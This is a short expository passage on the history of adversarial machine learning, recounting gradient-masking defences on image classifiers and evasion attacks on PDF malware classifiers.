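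Hiding how a model responds was not a reliable defence either. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on images with small adversarial changes, which made its gradients less useful to an attacker. The network misclassified 10.12% of images when they attacked it directly with larger changes, but 38.54% when they built the attack on a substitute, which still had useful gradients. When they trained the network with changes as large as those in the attack, the substitute attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

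A failed attack could also make a classifier seem safer than it was. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF classifier succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli later pointed out that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov went on to show, using the gradient method, that nonlinear PDF classifiers were vulnerable too.
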